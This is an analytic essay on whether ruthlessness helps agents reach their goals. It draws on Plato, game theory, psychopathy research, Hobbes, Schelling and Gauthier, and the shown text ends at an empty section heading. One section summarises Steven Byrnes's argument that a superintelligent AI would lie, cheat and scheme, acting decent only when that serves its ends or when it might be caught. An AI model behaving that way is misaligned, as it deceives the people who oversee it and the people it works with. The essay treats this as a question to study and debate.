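# Do psychopathy and instrumental rationality show that ruthless agents reach their goals more efficiently?

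## The claim and how it can be tested

The belief that ruthlessness helps people reach their goals appears in moral and political philosophy from Plato's dialogues to Machiavelli's advice to princes. Its supporters hold that people without scruples have an advantage because they can lie, betray or do harm whenever that is useful and behave well the rest of the time. They cite successful tyrants and cold-blooded executives, and they argue that morality forbids some effective means to a goal and adds none. Modern psychology seems to supply a test case in the psychopath, whom films and popular books portray as calculating and without a conscience.

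A ruthless agent gives no weight to other people's welfare or to moral norms, except where they affect its own goals. A moral constraint is a disposition not to take certain actions, such as lying or betraying someone, even when they would serve the agent's goal. The strong form of the claim is that any agent, whatever its goal, gets more of what it wants when it has fewer moral constraints. The weak form is that fewer constraints help in some settings, such as when two people meet only once or when nobody can trace the act.

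The weak form of the claim is hard to deny: a thief who is certain to escape, for example, keeps the money. The strong form is much easier to refute, because one clear case of a constraint that benefits the agent who has it would be enough. Most of the questions worth answering fall between the two: which settings reward ruthlessness, how common those settings are, and whether an agent can recognise them in advance.

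### The ring of Gyges

The best-known statement of the claim is in Book 2 of Plato's *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Glaucon, Plato's brother, tells of a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it inwards on his finger makes him invisible. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and argues that both men would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they pleased. On this view, people accept justice as a compromise because they would most like to do wrong unpunished but most fear suffering wrong with no power to retaliate, so they settle for laws that rule out both.

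Glaucon does not believe this, but he argues for it as forcefully as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it. He describes a perfectly unjust man whom everybody thinks just. Admirers of injustice, Glaucon says, would claim that this man trades "always to his own advantage, because he has no misgivings about injustice", and that he wins every contest, public or private, grows rich, helps his friends and harms his enemies. The just man whom everybody thinks unjust is whipped, tortured on the rack, blinded and finally impaled.

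This is the strong form of the claim, but the comparison is a poor test of it. Glaucon gives the unjust man courage, strength, money, friends, eloquence and the skill to recover from mistakes. He also swaps the two men's reputations. Any of these could explain why one life goes better than the other. The ring raises a similar problem because it removes the risk of detection, which is much of the downside of ruthlessness in ordinary life. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus comes close to this point when he imagines someone objecting that wickedness is often hard to conceal. He replies that "nothing great is easy" and that the unjust can form secret brotherhoods and political clubs, and learn from teachers of rhetoric how to persuade courts and assemblies. But all of that takes effort and money, and whether the gains outweigh the effort and expense is an empirical question that a thought experiment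 cannot answer.

### Rationality, efficiency and kinds of success

Instrumental rationality means choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Some philosophers hold that it is the whole of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that this view seems to threaten the authority of morality, because it implies that agents are not irrational to refuse a moral act that would serve none of their ends. That conclusion permits ruthlessness in some cases, but it does not imply that ruthless people are good at choosing means. The entry also describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to smoke and lights up. He takes the right means to what he intends at that moment but works against what he wants most. The example is relevant to psychopathy because the diagnosis covers impulsive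 people as well as callous ones.

One person reaches a goal more efficiently than another if they get more of it with the same losses and risks, or the same amount with fewer. These include spending money and time, risking punishment, making enemies and losing partners who will not deal with them again. Most people have several goals at once, which makes efficiency harder to measure. Way observes in *Instrumental Rationality* that even if flying is the best way to get from London to Paris, a slower route may be rational for someone who wants to visit friends along the way. Similarly, a manager who wants both a promotion and friends at work may pass up the fastest route to promotion, which an observer who counted only promotions would record as a failure.

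Success can mean gaining power, performing well in power, or achieving one's ends over a lifetime. Glaucon's story of the shepherd ends when he takes the kingdom, so we don't learn how he ruled or how long he lasted. But Glaucon finally asks Socrates whether the just or the unjust man is happier when each has lived out his character until death. A person can easily succeed in one sense and fail in another. Someone who wins promotion by taking credit for colleagues' work may then lead a team that hides its best ideas from the boss. A ruler may hold a throne for decades while the country grows poorer, and count this a success if the throne was all that mattered. Evidence that callous people rise faster therefore does not show that they lead better or end up with more of what they wanted.

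### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the conflict between self-interest and cooperation with a two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

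| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Player A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, so in a single game with a stranger, a player who refuses to betray others loses one or two points. This is a clear example of the weak claim. But B can reason in the same way, and if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated.

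Repeating the game can change which strategy earns more, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. If A plays ten rounds against an opponent who uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, A earns 30 points by always cooperating. By always defecting, A earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The opponent then finishes with 9, so A beats the opponent but earns less than half of what cooperating would have earned. Judging efficiency only by who won would therefore make defection look like the better strategy.

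If A knows that the tenth round is the last, A can score 32 points instead of 30 by cooperating for nine rounds and betraying in the tenth. A ruthless player who plans ahead would do this, and nobody could tell such a player from an honest one during the first nine rounds. Ruthless agents therefore need not betray constantly. Their behavior depends on how long the relationship will last, whether they know when it will end, and how well they can hold back until then.

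### How psychologists measure callousness

Researchers study ruthlessness through related traits because no psychological test measures it directly. The best known of these traits is psychopathy, which combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. The standard instrument in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). Trained raters interview a person, read the institutional files and give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items. The maximum score is 40, and North American researchers usually take 30 as the cut-off for psychopathy. Eight items form Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as lack of empathy, while ten form Factor 2, which covers impulsivity, irresponsibility and antisocial behaviour, and the remaining two belong to neither factor.

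The total score is far from a measure of ruthlessness. A person who is wholly callous and manipulative, but disciplined and never in trouble, gets 16 points for Factor 1 and at most 20 in total, even with full marks on the two items outside both factors. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) put prisoners with 20 points or fewer in its low-psychopathy group. Its high-psychopathy group, with 30 or more, averaged 12.1 out of 16 on Factor 1 and 16.9 out of 20 on Factor 2, and everyone in it with a recorded Factor 2 score had at least 11. A ruthless but disciplined person would therefore fall well short of the cut-off for the high group, and the people who reach it are nearly always impulsive too. When psychopathic offenders do worse than other prisoners on a laboratory task, we can't tell from the total score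 whether Factor 1 or Factor 2 traits are responsible.

The checklist also builds some failure into the definition of psychopathy. Ava Green (2026), a forensic psychologist at City St George's, University of London, explains that raters take account of poor work history, unstable relationships and criminal records. A successful person therefore scores lower on such items. *Validation of the Psychopathic Processing and Personality Assessment in the Czech Republic* (2026) raises the related objection that explaining criminal behaviour by psychopathy is partly circular if criminal behaviour counts as a symptom of psychopathy.

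Outside prisons, researchers seldom have files to read, so they use questionnaires in which people rate how well statements describe them. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale has separate scores for primary traits (callousness and manipulation) and secondary traits (impulsivity and antisocial conduct), which are more useful for judging ruthlessness than a single total.

A correlation measures how well the questionnaires agree with the checklist, and many of the later findings about careers and income are also correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Suppose that 100 ruthless and 100 scrupulous employees compete for 100 promotions. If ruthlessness and promotion correlate at 0.10, then 55 of the ruthless and 45 of the scrupulous get promoted. The square of 0.10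 is 0.01, so ruthlessness accounts for 1% of the variation in who gets promoted. At a correlation of 0.40, 70 of the ruthless and 30 of the scrupulous would get promoted.

*Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) gives correlations of 0.29 to 0.44 between questionnaire scores and checklist totals, which means the two methods share about 8% to 19% of their variation. Agreement is much worse on the callous and manipulative traits, where the shared variation is below 3% in some studies, a correlation of about 0.17 at most. A student with a high primary score and a prisoner with a high Factor 1 rating may therefore have little in common. The questionnaires also rely on people to admit their own dishonesty, and participants with psychopathic traits have proved better than others at faking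 a good impression on them. In eight studies that used both methods, Eisenbarth and colleagues found no difference in how the scores related to emotional tasks. But neither kind of score related to the tasks at all, so this is weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't affect the results.

Research on ordinary working people often uses two other measures, the dark triad and disagreeableness. The dark triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, treated as traits that everyone has to some degree. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants and correlated each trait with affective empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings. The correlation was −0.13 for narcissism and −0.29 for Machiavellianism, and psychopathy had the strongest negative link of the three. Disagreeableness is the low end of the personality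 trait agreeableness and involves quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish conduct. It is arguably a cleaner measure than psychopathy, which also goes with low conscientiousness. But quarrelsome people are not necessarily ruthless, and a clever ruthless person would often have good reason to be pleasant.

### The dispute over psychopathy

Some researchers doubt that psychopathy is a real condition. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen of the University of Toronto compared five common claims with research published between 1980 and 2024. The claims are that people with the diagnosis are exceptionally dangerous, that they do not respond to treatment, that they lack empathy or some other moral capacity, that they have a brain-based disorder, and that scientists can largely explain this disorder. Larsen concluded that the research fails to support some of the claims and contradicts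 the others. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that keeps gaining believers although research has discredited it. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, he argued that the PCL-R selects people without measuring anything. In his view, raters pick out offenders who seem callous to them, and later tests find nothing else that sets those offenders apart.

The brain research is more mixed, but it gives little support to the traditional picture. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), including Larsen, found mostly null results in their review, *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*. Radecki and colleagues, whose sample was much larger than those of most earlier studies, found that high scorers had a larger cortical surface area. Surface area predicted about 8% of the variation in Factor 1 scores among men whose data had not been used to build the model. The larger surface area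 was unexpected because earlier studies had mostly reported reduced grey matter.

Empathy matters more for the question of ruthlessness. In *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (2025), Larsen and three colleagues reviewed 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist scales. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises the results. Of 1,672 reported effects, 1,490 (89%) were not statistically significant. If a real difference exists, studies with more statistical power are more likely to detect it, so they should produce fewer null results. The reviewers found the opposite, with 89% null results in the high-powered studies and 81% in the low-powered ones. They inferred that many of the positive findings were probably false.

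A null result does not prove that two groups are the same, and a count of significant results cannot show how large any difference is. A meta-analysis would have estimated the size, but the reviewers judged it unworkable because more than a third of the studies had reported their statistics incompletely. Of the 1,672 tests, 182 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 84 at the usual 5% threshold. The surplus may come from flexible analysis, as the reviewers suspect, or from a real deficit that only some of the tests detect.

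Green defends that second possibility. She accepts that the checklist assessments in these studies were thorough and suggests that the tests of empathy are at fault. Many of them ask people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, or to describe themselves on a questionnaire. Someone may recognise distress without caring about it, or may have ordinary empathy and suppress it when it gets in the way. She adds that samples differ, because Factor 1 traits are relatively more common in the general population and Factor 2 traits in prisons.

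Some evidence supports her view. Radecki and colleagues found that Factor 1 was associated with lower self-reported concern for others, but not with less perspective-taking. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026), psychopathic traits correlated at −0.55 with cognitive empathy, the understanding of other people's feelings, on a self-report questionnaire, but at −0.04 on a performance test. Whether a deficit appears can evidently depend on the test. The idea that psychopathic people switch empathy off at will is harder to assess, because almost any normal score in the laboratory would be compatible with it. Roy, Mezhenska and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure*, defend the construct on other grounds, arguing that its traits fall into the same four groups in prisons and in the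 community. This is evidence that the traits have a stable structure, but it does not settle whether high scorers lack concern for others.

If Larsen is right, a prisoner who scores 32 may care about other people as much as one who scores 15, so the higher scorer's successes and failures tell us little about how people without scruples fare. If Green is right, the callousness is real but appears mainly when something is at stake, so money games and careers would be better evidence than photographs of faces.

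### Selection effects

Evidence can also be distorted by selection effects, which arise when researchers observe only some cases, such as winners or prisoners. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ruthless and 1,000 scrupulous people seeking high office, 20 of the ruthless and 10 of the scrupulous succeed, while 300 of the ruthless and 50 of the scrupulous go to prison. A biographer of the office-holders would find that two in three were ruthless and might conclude that ruthlessness works, while a prison psychologist would find that six in seven of the prisoners were ruthless and might conclude that it ruins those who try it. Researchers would have to follow all 2,000 people from the start to learn that ruthlessness raised the chance of office from 1% to 2% and the chance of prison from 5% to 30%. Whether ruthlessness is worth the risk depends on how much a person wants office and how much they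 mind prison.

Radecki and colleagues cite estimates that about 1.2% of adults in the general population have high psychopathy on the PCL-R, compared with up to 25% of prisoners. Part of that gap arises because the checklist gives points for antisocial behaviour. Prison studies also leave out equally callous people who were never caught, just as studies of chief executives leave out callous managers whose employers dismissed them before they reached the top.

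## The argument that moral constraints can only cost an agent

Glaucon's unjust man wins his contests because he can do anything the just man can do and more. The same reasoning applies to agents without a magic ring. Removing a moral constraint gives an agent more actions to choose from and takes none away, so its best option, by its own standards, is at least as good as before. The agent can still act honestly or kindly whenever that serves its goals. A constraint therefore never helps an agent and sometimes leaves it worse off.

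### The larger set of options

Moral constraints can remove actions from an agent's options but cannot add any. The best action they permit therefore cannot serve the agent's goal better than the best action available without them. If the constraints permit that best action, the agent loses nothing by following them. Otherwise, its loss is the difference between how well the two actions serve its goal.

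Suppose a used-car dealer can sell a faulty car for £5,000 by hiding the fault or for £3,000 by admitting it. A dealer who refuses to lie gets £3,000 and a ruthless one gets £5,000. If another buyer brings a mechanic who is certain to find the fault, and a lie would lose the sale, the ruthless dealer admits the fault and also gets £3,000. The ruthless dealer therefore does better than the honest one with the first buyer and equally well with the second.

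The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if each action has the same value whichever set of actions the agent can choose from. Suppose now that the car is in perfect order and worth £5,000, and that local buyers have a fair idea which dealers would lie to them. They pay the scrupulous dealer £5,000 but offer the ruthless one £4,000, to allow for the chance that he is hiding a fault. The ruthless dealer loses £1,000 because he would have lied about a faulty car, even though he is telling the truth about this one.

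The value of an action can therefore depend on how other people respond to the agent's disposition as well as on the action itself. An agent that might do anything in A must choose its best action given how others treat such agents, while an agent confined to M is treated as one that others can trust. Logic alone does not determine which agent ends up with more. The argument holds only if others respond solely to what an agent does, not to what it is disposed to do, and if the agent finds its best action without error or effort.

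### Byrnes and strategy-stealing

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a current version of the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post written as a dialogue with a fictional optimist. He uses "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to mean AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms without human help. He predicts that unless researchers invent new techniques, such an AI would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

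Most of the post is about how such an AI would arise. Byrnes argues that only two methods of producing impressive behaviour work in practice. An AI can imitate people, which is how he thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities, or it can search for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants, which he calls consequentialism. He believes that superintelligence requires consequentialism and that such search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". This is a prediction about engineering, and an AI could turn out ruthless by default yet still achieve less than a scrupulous AI of equal ability.

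Byrnes makes the claim about effectiveness in the discussion under the post, where he calls his argument "strategy-stealing". He compares a clever person who has a ruthless drive to have as many grandchildren as possible with someone who has the normal human drives, such as falling in love. Byrnes maintains that the ruthless person will have more grandchildren, because they can notice and copy anything the ordinary person does that is a good way to have them. This applies the argument from the larger set of options to a whole way of life.

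Byrnes raises the difficulty that evolution rewards having descendants, yet it produced people who want love for its own sake. He suggests that evolution had no way to build a ruthless drive for grandchildren into the brain, and he thinks humans are too bad at long-term planning to be very effective as ruthless agents. He argues that neither limit would apply to the AI training he has in mind, so training would at best be neutral between scheming and real honesty and would more likely favour scheming. He assumes that nobody can read the AI's mind.

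The strategy-stealing argument describes what an ideal planner could do. If human beings plan too badly to make ruthlessness effective, it gives no reason to expect tyrants or cold-blooded executives to do better than their scrupulous rivals. Byrnes openly states the assumption about mind-reading, which is the premise that others cannot respond to an agent's disposition.

Several commenters disputed that premise. One wrote that secretly exploiting friends and a partner whenever it was safe would fail badly in the long run, because people are good at reading each other and keeping up two stories takes mental effort. Byrnes replied that keeping up two stories is easy, since people switch easily between discussing a television show's plot and discussing its actors. He thinks lying tires most people emotionally rather than intellectually, so a sociopath would feel little strain. He added that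 losing deep friendships hurts only someone who wanted them.

Byrnes is right that an agent loses nothing by going without something it never wanted. But an agent with no interest in friendship may still need the loans, warnings and job recommendations that friends provide, and it will lose these if its friends withdraw.

The same commenter described an evolutionary contest in which sociopathic men trick women into partnerships and then leave, women learn to check harder for commitment, and decent men develop credible signals of their decency. Another commenter imagined cooperative agents that recognise ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them, so that the ruthless agents do a lot of damage but never gain much power. Byrnes answered that this seemed to require AIs that can read each other's minds, because otherwise a smart ruthless AI would behave well whenever that served its goals. The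 commenter expected AIs to be able to infer a good deal about how other AIs make decisions by watching their behaviour. Such inferences could be accurate enough to affect who gets invited into a coalition, even though they fall short of mind-reading.

In a later post, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes writes that anyone choosing a partner to live or work with prefers real kindness to kindness as a means to an end, and tries hard to find out which is present, because circumstances may change and make betrayal profitable. Byrnes uses this to warn against trusting an AI that merely acts kindly. It also counts against strategy-stealing among people, because this scrutiny can put a ruthless person at a disadvantage. Someone who fails the check loses the partnership, however well they have behaved so far.

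### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

The dispute between Byrnes and his commenters has a close precedent in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), where Thomas Hobbes gives the case for ruthlessness to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole reasons that because everyone is responsible for their own survival and contentment, it cannot be against reason to keep an agreement when that is to one's benefit and break it when it isn't. He thinks this is especially clear when the gain, such as a kingdom, would put someone beyond other people's blame and power. Hobbes remarks that by such reasoning "Succesfull wickednesse hath obtained the Name of Vertue".

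Hobbes limits his reply to cases in which the other party has already kept their side of the bargain or some power can make them keep it. Where neither side has any security, he thinks the promise does not bind. He also argues that an act that foreseeably tends to a man's destruction is unreasonable, even if an accident he could not have expected makes it turn out well for him. On this view, a usurper who dies old and rich may have been lucky, so his career is poor evidence that usurpation was a sensible choice.

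The main part of Hobbes's reply is that everyone depends on allies, because without a common power to keep the peace, nobody is strong or clever enough to survive alone. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can join or stay in a society only if its other members make a mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on such mistakes for his security. Hobbes argues much the same about seizing a throne by rebellion. The rebel has no good reason to expect success, and if he does succeed, he teaches others to take the throne the same way.

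The weak point in Hobbes's reply is its assumption that a covenant-breaker declares his policy. A Foole who betrays in secret declares nothing, and a careful one can estimate how often other people make mistakes. If each betrayal has a 1 in 200 chance of discovery, a single betrayal for a large prize may be a good bet. But over 100 such betrayals, the chance of at least one discovery is about 39%, and the penalty Hobbes has in mind is expulsion from the group, which in a state of war means death. His reply is therefore more convincing against a policy of betraying whenever it looks profitable than against one well-chosen betrayal.

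Even if the reply succeeds, it does not change the Foole's motives. Hobbes himself holds that an unrighteous man who refrains from wrongdoing out of fear is still unrighteous, because he acts for the apparent benefit. A ruthless agent could agree with all of *Leviathan* and keep covenants for the time being. To show that a moral constraint benefits an agent, someone would have to show that a person who values keeping covenants for its own sake does better than one who keeps them out of calculation.

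### Schelling and Frank on commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an agent can gain by having fewer options. If a general burns the bridge behind his army, it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this knows that the army will have to fight. Schelling also pointed out that corporations have the right to be sued as one of their legal privileges. A borrower whom the lender can't sue will have trouble getting a loan.

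Schelling's case of a kidnapper who loses his nerve shows why imitating decency is sometimes not enough. The kidnapper would like to free his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to go to the police. But both know that once free, the victim would have every reason to break the promise, and this puts him in danger. Schelling suggested that the victim might save himself by giving the kidnapper evidence of some shameful act of his own, so that each could ruin the other.

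A ruthless victim could copy everything an honest one says and does before his release. But the kidnapper's decision depends on whether he expects the victim to keep quiet afterwards, when talking would suit the victim better. The advice to be decent whenever it benefits him doesn't help the victim, because he would have to keep quiet after he had already been freed.

Agents with no morals can use most of Schelling's commitment devices. A ruthless general can burn bridges, and a ruthless firm can sign contracts that a court will enforce. Byrnes relies on this point in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, where he doubts that groups of kind AIs would outcompete groups of callous ones, because advanced AIs could coordinate through sophisticated contracts, form groups made up of copies of themselves, or merge by jointly designing a successor. An AI that binds itself by contract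 still gives up options to gain partners, so the example counts against the idea that more options are always better.

Robert Frank, another economist, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make people keep commitments that contracts cannot enforce. He imagines a talented cook and a shrewd manager who could run a successful restaurant together. The manager could take money from the till and the cook could accept kickbacks from suppliers, each without the other detecting it. If they expect each other to cheat, they will not open the restaurant, but they can open it and prosper if both would feel too guilty to cheat and each can tell this about the other. Frank thought that people often can tell, because blushing, tone of voice and facial expression are hard to control.

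A conscience attracts partners only if others can detect it, so this part of Frank's theory depends on how well people can spot a likely cheat. Researchers have tested this with prisoner's dilemmas. Frank did not expect detection to be perfect or free, and he concluded that honest people and cheats would probably coexist. To see why, suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, two cheats earn 2 each, and a cheat who fools an honest partner earns 6 while the partner gets 0. An honest person can pay 1 to check a stranger's character and be sure of an honest partner, which leaves 3.

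An honest person who skips the check earns 4 multiplied by the proportion of honest people in the population. If more than 75% are honest, this is more than the 3 they would earn by checking, so honest people stop checking. Cheats then do better than honest people and become more common. Once fewer than 75% are honest, checking is worthwhile again, cheats can find only other cheats to work with, and honest people do better. In a population that has settled near 75%, the survival of either group is not evidence that its strategy is better.

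### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier turned the idea of commitment into a theory of rational choice in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Darwall (2022) summarises it, Gauthier starts from the claim that people who always try to maximise their own utility are likely to end up with less of it than if they accepted a different theory. In a prisoner's dilemma they would often do better to make an agreement and keep it. But others will often make such agreements only with people disposed to keep them.

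Gauthier therefore compares two types of agent instead of two actions, and Joseph Mintoff (1993) explains the difference in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. A straightforward maximiser keeps a promise if and only if doing so has the highest expected value for them at the time. A constrained maximiser is disposed, in certain situations, to keep an agreement for its own sake. A straightforward maximiser who cares only about their own goals is a ruthless agent.

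Constrained maximisers estimate how likely the other party is to cooperate, and they cooperate only if they expect to do better than they would if nobody cooperated, so they decline to cooperate with someone they expect to cheat. Gauthier also limits where the constraint applies. Robert Sugden notes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier called a perfectly competitive market "a morally free zone", because each person's pursuit of self-interest there already leads to an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

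Whether constraint benefits an agent depends on how often people misjudge each other, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose exploiting a partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual non-cooperation 1/3 and being exploited 0. People meet at random, and a proportion r of them are constrained maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained one is fooled with probability q, cooperates and gets 0. In all other meetings, nobody cooperates and both get 1/3.

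A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and successful recognition then raises their payoff by 1/3, from 1/3 to 2/3. They meet a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and a mistake then lowers their payoff by 1/3, from 1/3 to 0. Their expected payoff is

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by fooling a constrained one, which happens with probability rq and raises their payoff by 2/3, from 1/3 to 1. Their expected payoff is

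1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Rearranging gives the condition

p/q > (1 + r)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, r is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. The requirement is much stricter where constrained maximisers are rare.

| Constrained maximisers in the population | How many times as likely as exploitation recognition must be |
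|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 |
| 25% | more than 5 |
| 50% | more than 3 |
| 90% | more than about 2.1 |

Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80% of the time and are fooled by straightforward maximisers 20% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 0.43 and straightforward maximisers 0.40. A modest rise in the rate of successful deception, to 30%, reverses the result, with constrained maximisers averaging 0.42 and straightforward maximisers 0.43. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and half the population still constrained, constrained maximisers do better if recognition is only slightly more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation.

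The proportion of constrained people matters as much as their skill at judging character. With recognition at 80% and deception at 20%, constrained agents do better than ruthless ones only if more than a third of the population are constrained. The same honest person, with the same skill, would therefore do better than a ruthless neighbour in one town and worse in another. This refutes the claim that constraints can only make an agent worse off, but it doesn't support the claim that honesty is always an advantage. The model also leaves out repeated trade with the same people, which gives even ruthless agents a reason to keep their word.

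### Whether it is enough to seem honest

The standard objection is that an agent gains from looking constrained, whether or not it is. Derek Parfit (2001) said of such dispositions in general that it would be best to appear to have them while actually remaining prudent. The ruthless agent would then benefit from trust and still be able to betray others.

Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this to work. He meant that others can judge their character better than by guesswork but without certainty, whereas everyone could see a transparent person's disposition and no one could see an opaque person's. In the calculation, q is zero if people are transparent, so constrained people do better than ruthless ones whenever they recognise each other at all. If ruthless people can imitate honest ones perfectly, honest people cooperate with both equally often, so p equals q and the ratio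 is 1. Ruthless people then always do better, because the ratio must exceed 2 for constraint to be the better strategy, even in a population made up almost entirely of constrained people.

Byrnes and his critics are therefore arguing about the size of p/q. The strategy-stealing argument holds for an agent that imitates honesty perfectly, but it can fail for one that gives itself away often enough. Gauthier did not measure how translucent people are, and his argument can be no stronger than the evidence on that point.

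A related difficulty is that even a sincere constrained maximiser would gain by dropping the disposition and keeping the money once a partner had trusted them and cooperated first. Gauthier's argument therefore needs a disposition that its owner cannot discard as soon as it becomes disadvantageous. Conscience may be such a disposition for most people, since they cannot stop feeling guilty just because guilt has become inconvenient. An agent that could edit its own motives at will would find it harder to be trustworthy, unless others could see the edits.

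Parfit also challenged Gauthier's early assumption that if it was reasonable to acquire a disposition because it would make one's life go better, it is rational to act on it. His counterexample is a disposition to carry out one's threats. Suppose a farmer tells a neighbour to hand over half the harvest or see both farms burn. If the neighbour can tell that the farmer would do it, the neighbour will probably comply, so the farmer benefits from the disposition. But if the neighbour refuses, acting on the disposition means burning down his own farm for nothing, which doesn't seem rational. Parfit added that it could also be in people's interests to be disposed to ignore threats, and a neighbour known for that would be a poor target.

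Whether it is rational to burn the farm does not affect the comparison of payoffs, which concerns only who ends up with more. The example does show that commitment can benefit menacing agents as well as honest ones. Schelling's sense of commitment covers both a gangster who everyone knows will take revenge however much it harms him and a merchant who everyone knows will keep her word. The argument from commitment supports moral constraints only where people want trustworthy partners and can choose whom to deal with.

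### Rules for agents with limited judgement

The argument from the larger set of options also assumes that an agent can find the best action in the set. Another commenter on Byrnes's post granted that ruthless consequentialism works well in the limit but argued that evolution produced something more like human morality because it works better for creatures with limited information and computing power. Byrnes replied that evolution built a brain that runs on consequentialist learning but gave it unusual rewards that make people care about each other. His reply explains how people come to be decent, but not why evolution favored decency over callousness. Byrnes also remarked that people plan too poorly to be effective ruthless agents, which is close to the commenter's point.

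An agent who is willing to betray others can do worse than one who never does, unless they judge the risk of detection well. Suppose that a betrayal gains 10 if it goes undetected and loses 200 if someone finds out. Half of all opportunities carry a 2% risk of detection and half carry a 10% risk. On average, the safer betrayals gain 5.8 each and the riskier ones lose 11. An agent who never betrays anyone gets 0. An agent who can always tell which opportunities are safer comes out ahead by taking only those, while one who can't tell and takes them all loses an average of 2.6 per betrayal.

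With these numbers, a person must judge the risk correctly about 65% of the time to do as well as someone who never betrays. At 70% accuracy, the average gain is 0.38 per opportunity, so never betraying is still better if the time and worry of studying each opportunity outweigh that gain. In real life, a 2% risk is hard to tell from a 10% risk, particularly for someone who wants the money.

A ruthless agent that knew its own limits could adopt the same rule as a policy. It would then behave like a scrupulous agent until an opportunity looked good enough to justify an exception. But some opportunities look that good only because the agent has misjudged them, so making exceptions for the best-looking ones will tend to select opportunities it has misjudged. A person who refuses to consider betrayal avoids this problem, but also misses the opportunities that really are as good as they look.

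Rules can also help people coordinate. Sugden describes two football teammates who must decide at the same moment, without speaking, whether to play a pass to the left or to the right. If both choose left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both choose right, the chance is 11%, and if they choose differently it is zero. A player who reasons only about his own best move cannot settle on right, even though it looks like the obvious answer, because right is best for him only if his teammate also chooses it, and his teammate faces the same problem.

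If both players picked a side at random, they would score about 5% of the time. Two players who follow the rule "do your part in whatever is best for the team" both go right and score 11% of the time. Gauthier believed that individually rational players could also reach this result, by following a principle that directs everyone to the best outcome. Sugden argues that such a principle is an answer to "What should we do?" and that a player who asks only "What should I do?" has no reason to follow it.

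Sugden's example supports rules but doesn't count directly against ruthlessness. Both footballers want the same outcome, and they would face the same puzzle if they were perfect altruists. A ruthless player who thinks in terms of the team's best plan can follow the rule as easily as anyone else. Ruthlessness makes a difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where following the joint plan means giving up what a player could gain by betrayal.

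Frank suggested that guilt might help even a person whose character nobody else could read. The reward for cheating usually comes at once, while the punishment comes later if at all, and people tend to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Guilt is immediate too, so it can stop someone from taking a small gain today that would make them lose a job or a business partner next year. A person who feels no guilt has to get the same result through foresight and self-control.

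## Psychopathic offenders in learning and gambling tasks

People who feel little guilt have to rely on foresight and self-control. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether offenders diagnosed as psychopathic have enough of either. They give each offender a simple goal, such as winning money or avoiding an electric shock, and record how well he learns which actions achieve it.

These tasks can show whether psychopathic offenders, who inspired the popular image of the calculating egoist, are good at calculating. They cannot show whether ruthlessness helps people reach their goals, because nobody else's welfare is at stake and a ruthless person cannot gain by lying or betraying anyone.

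### Lykken's maze

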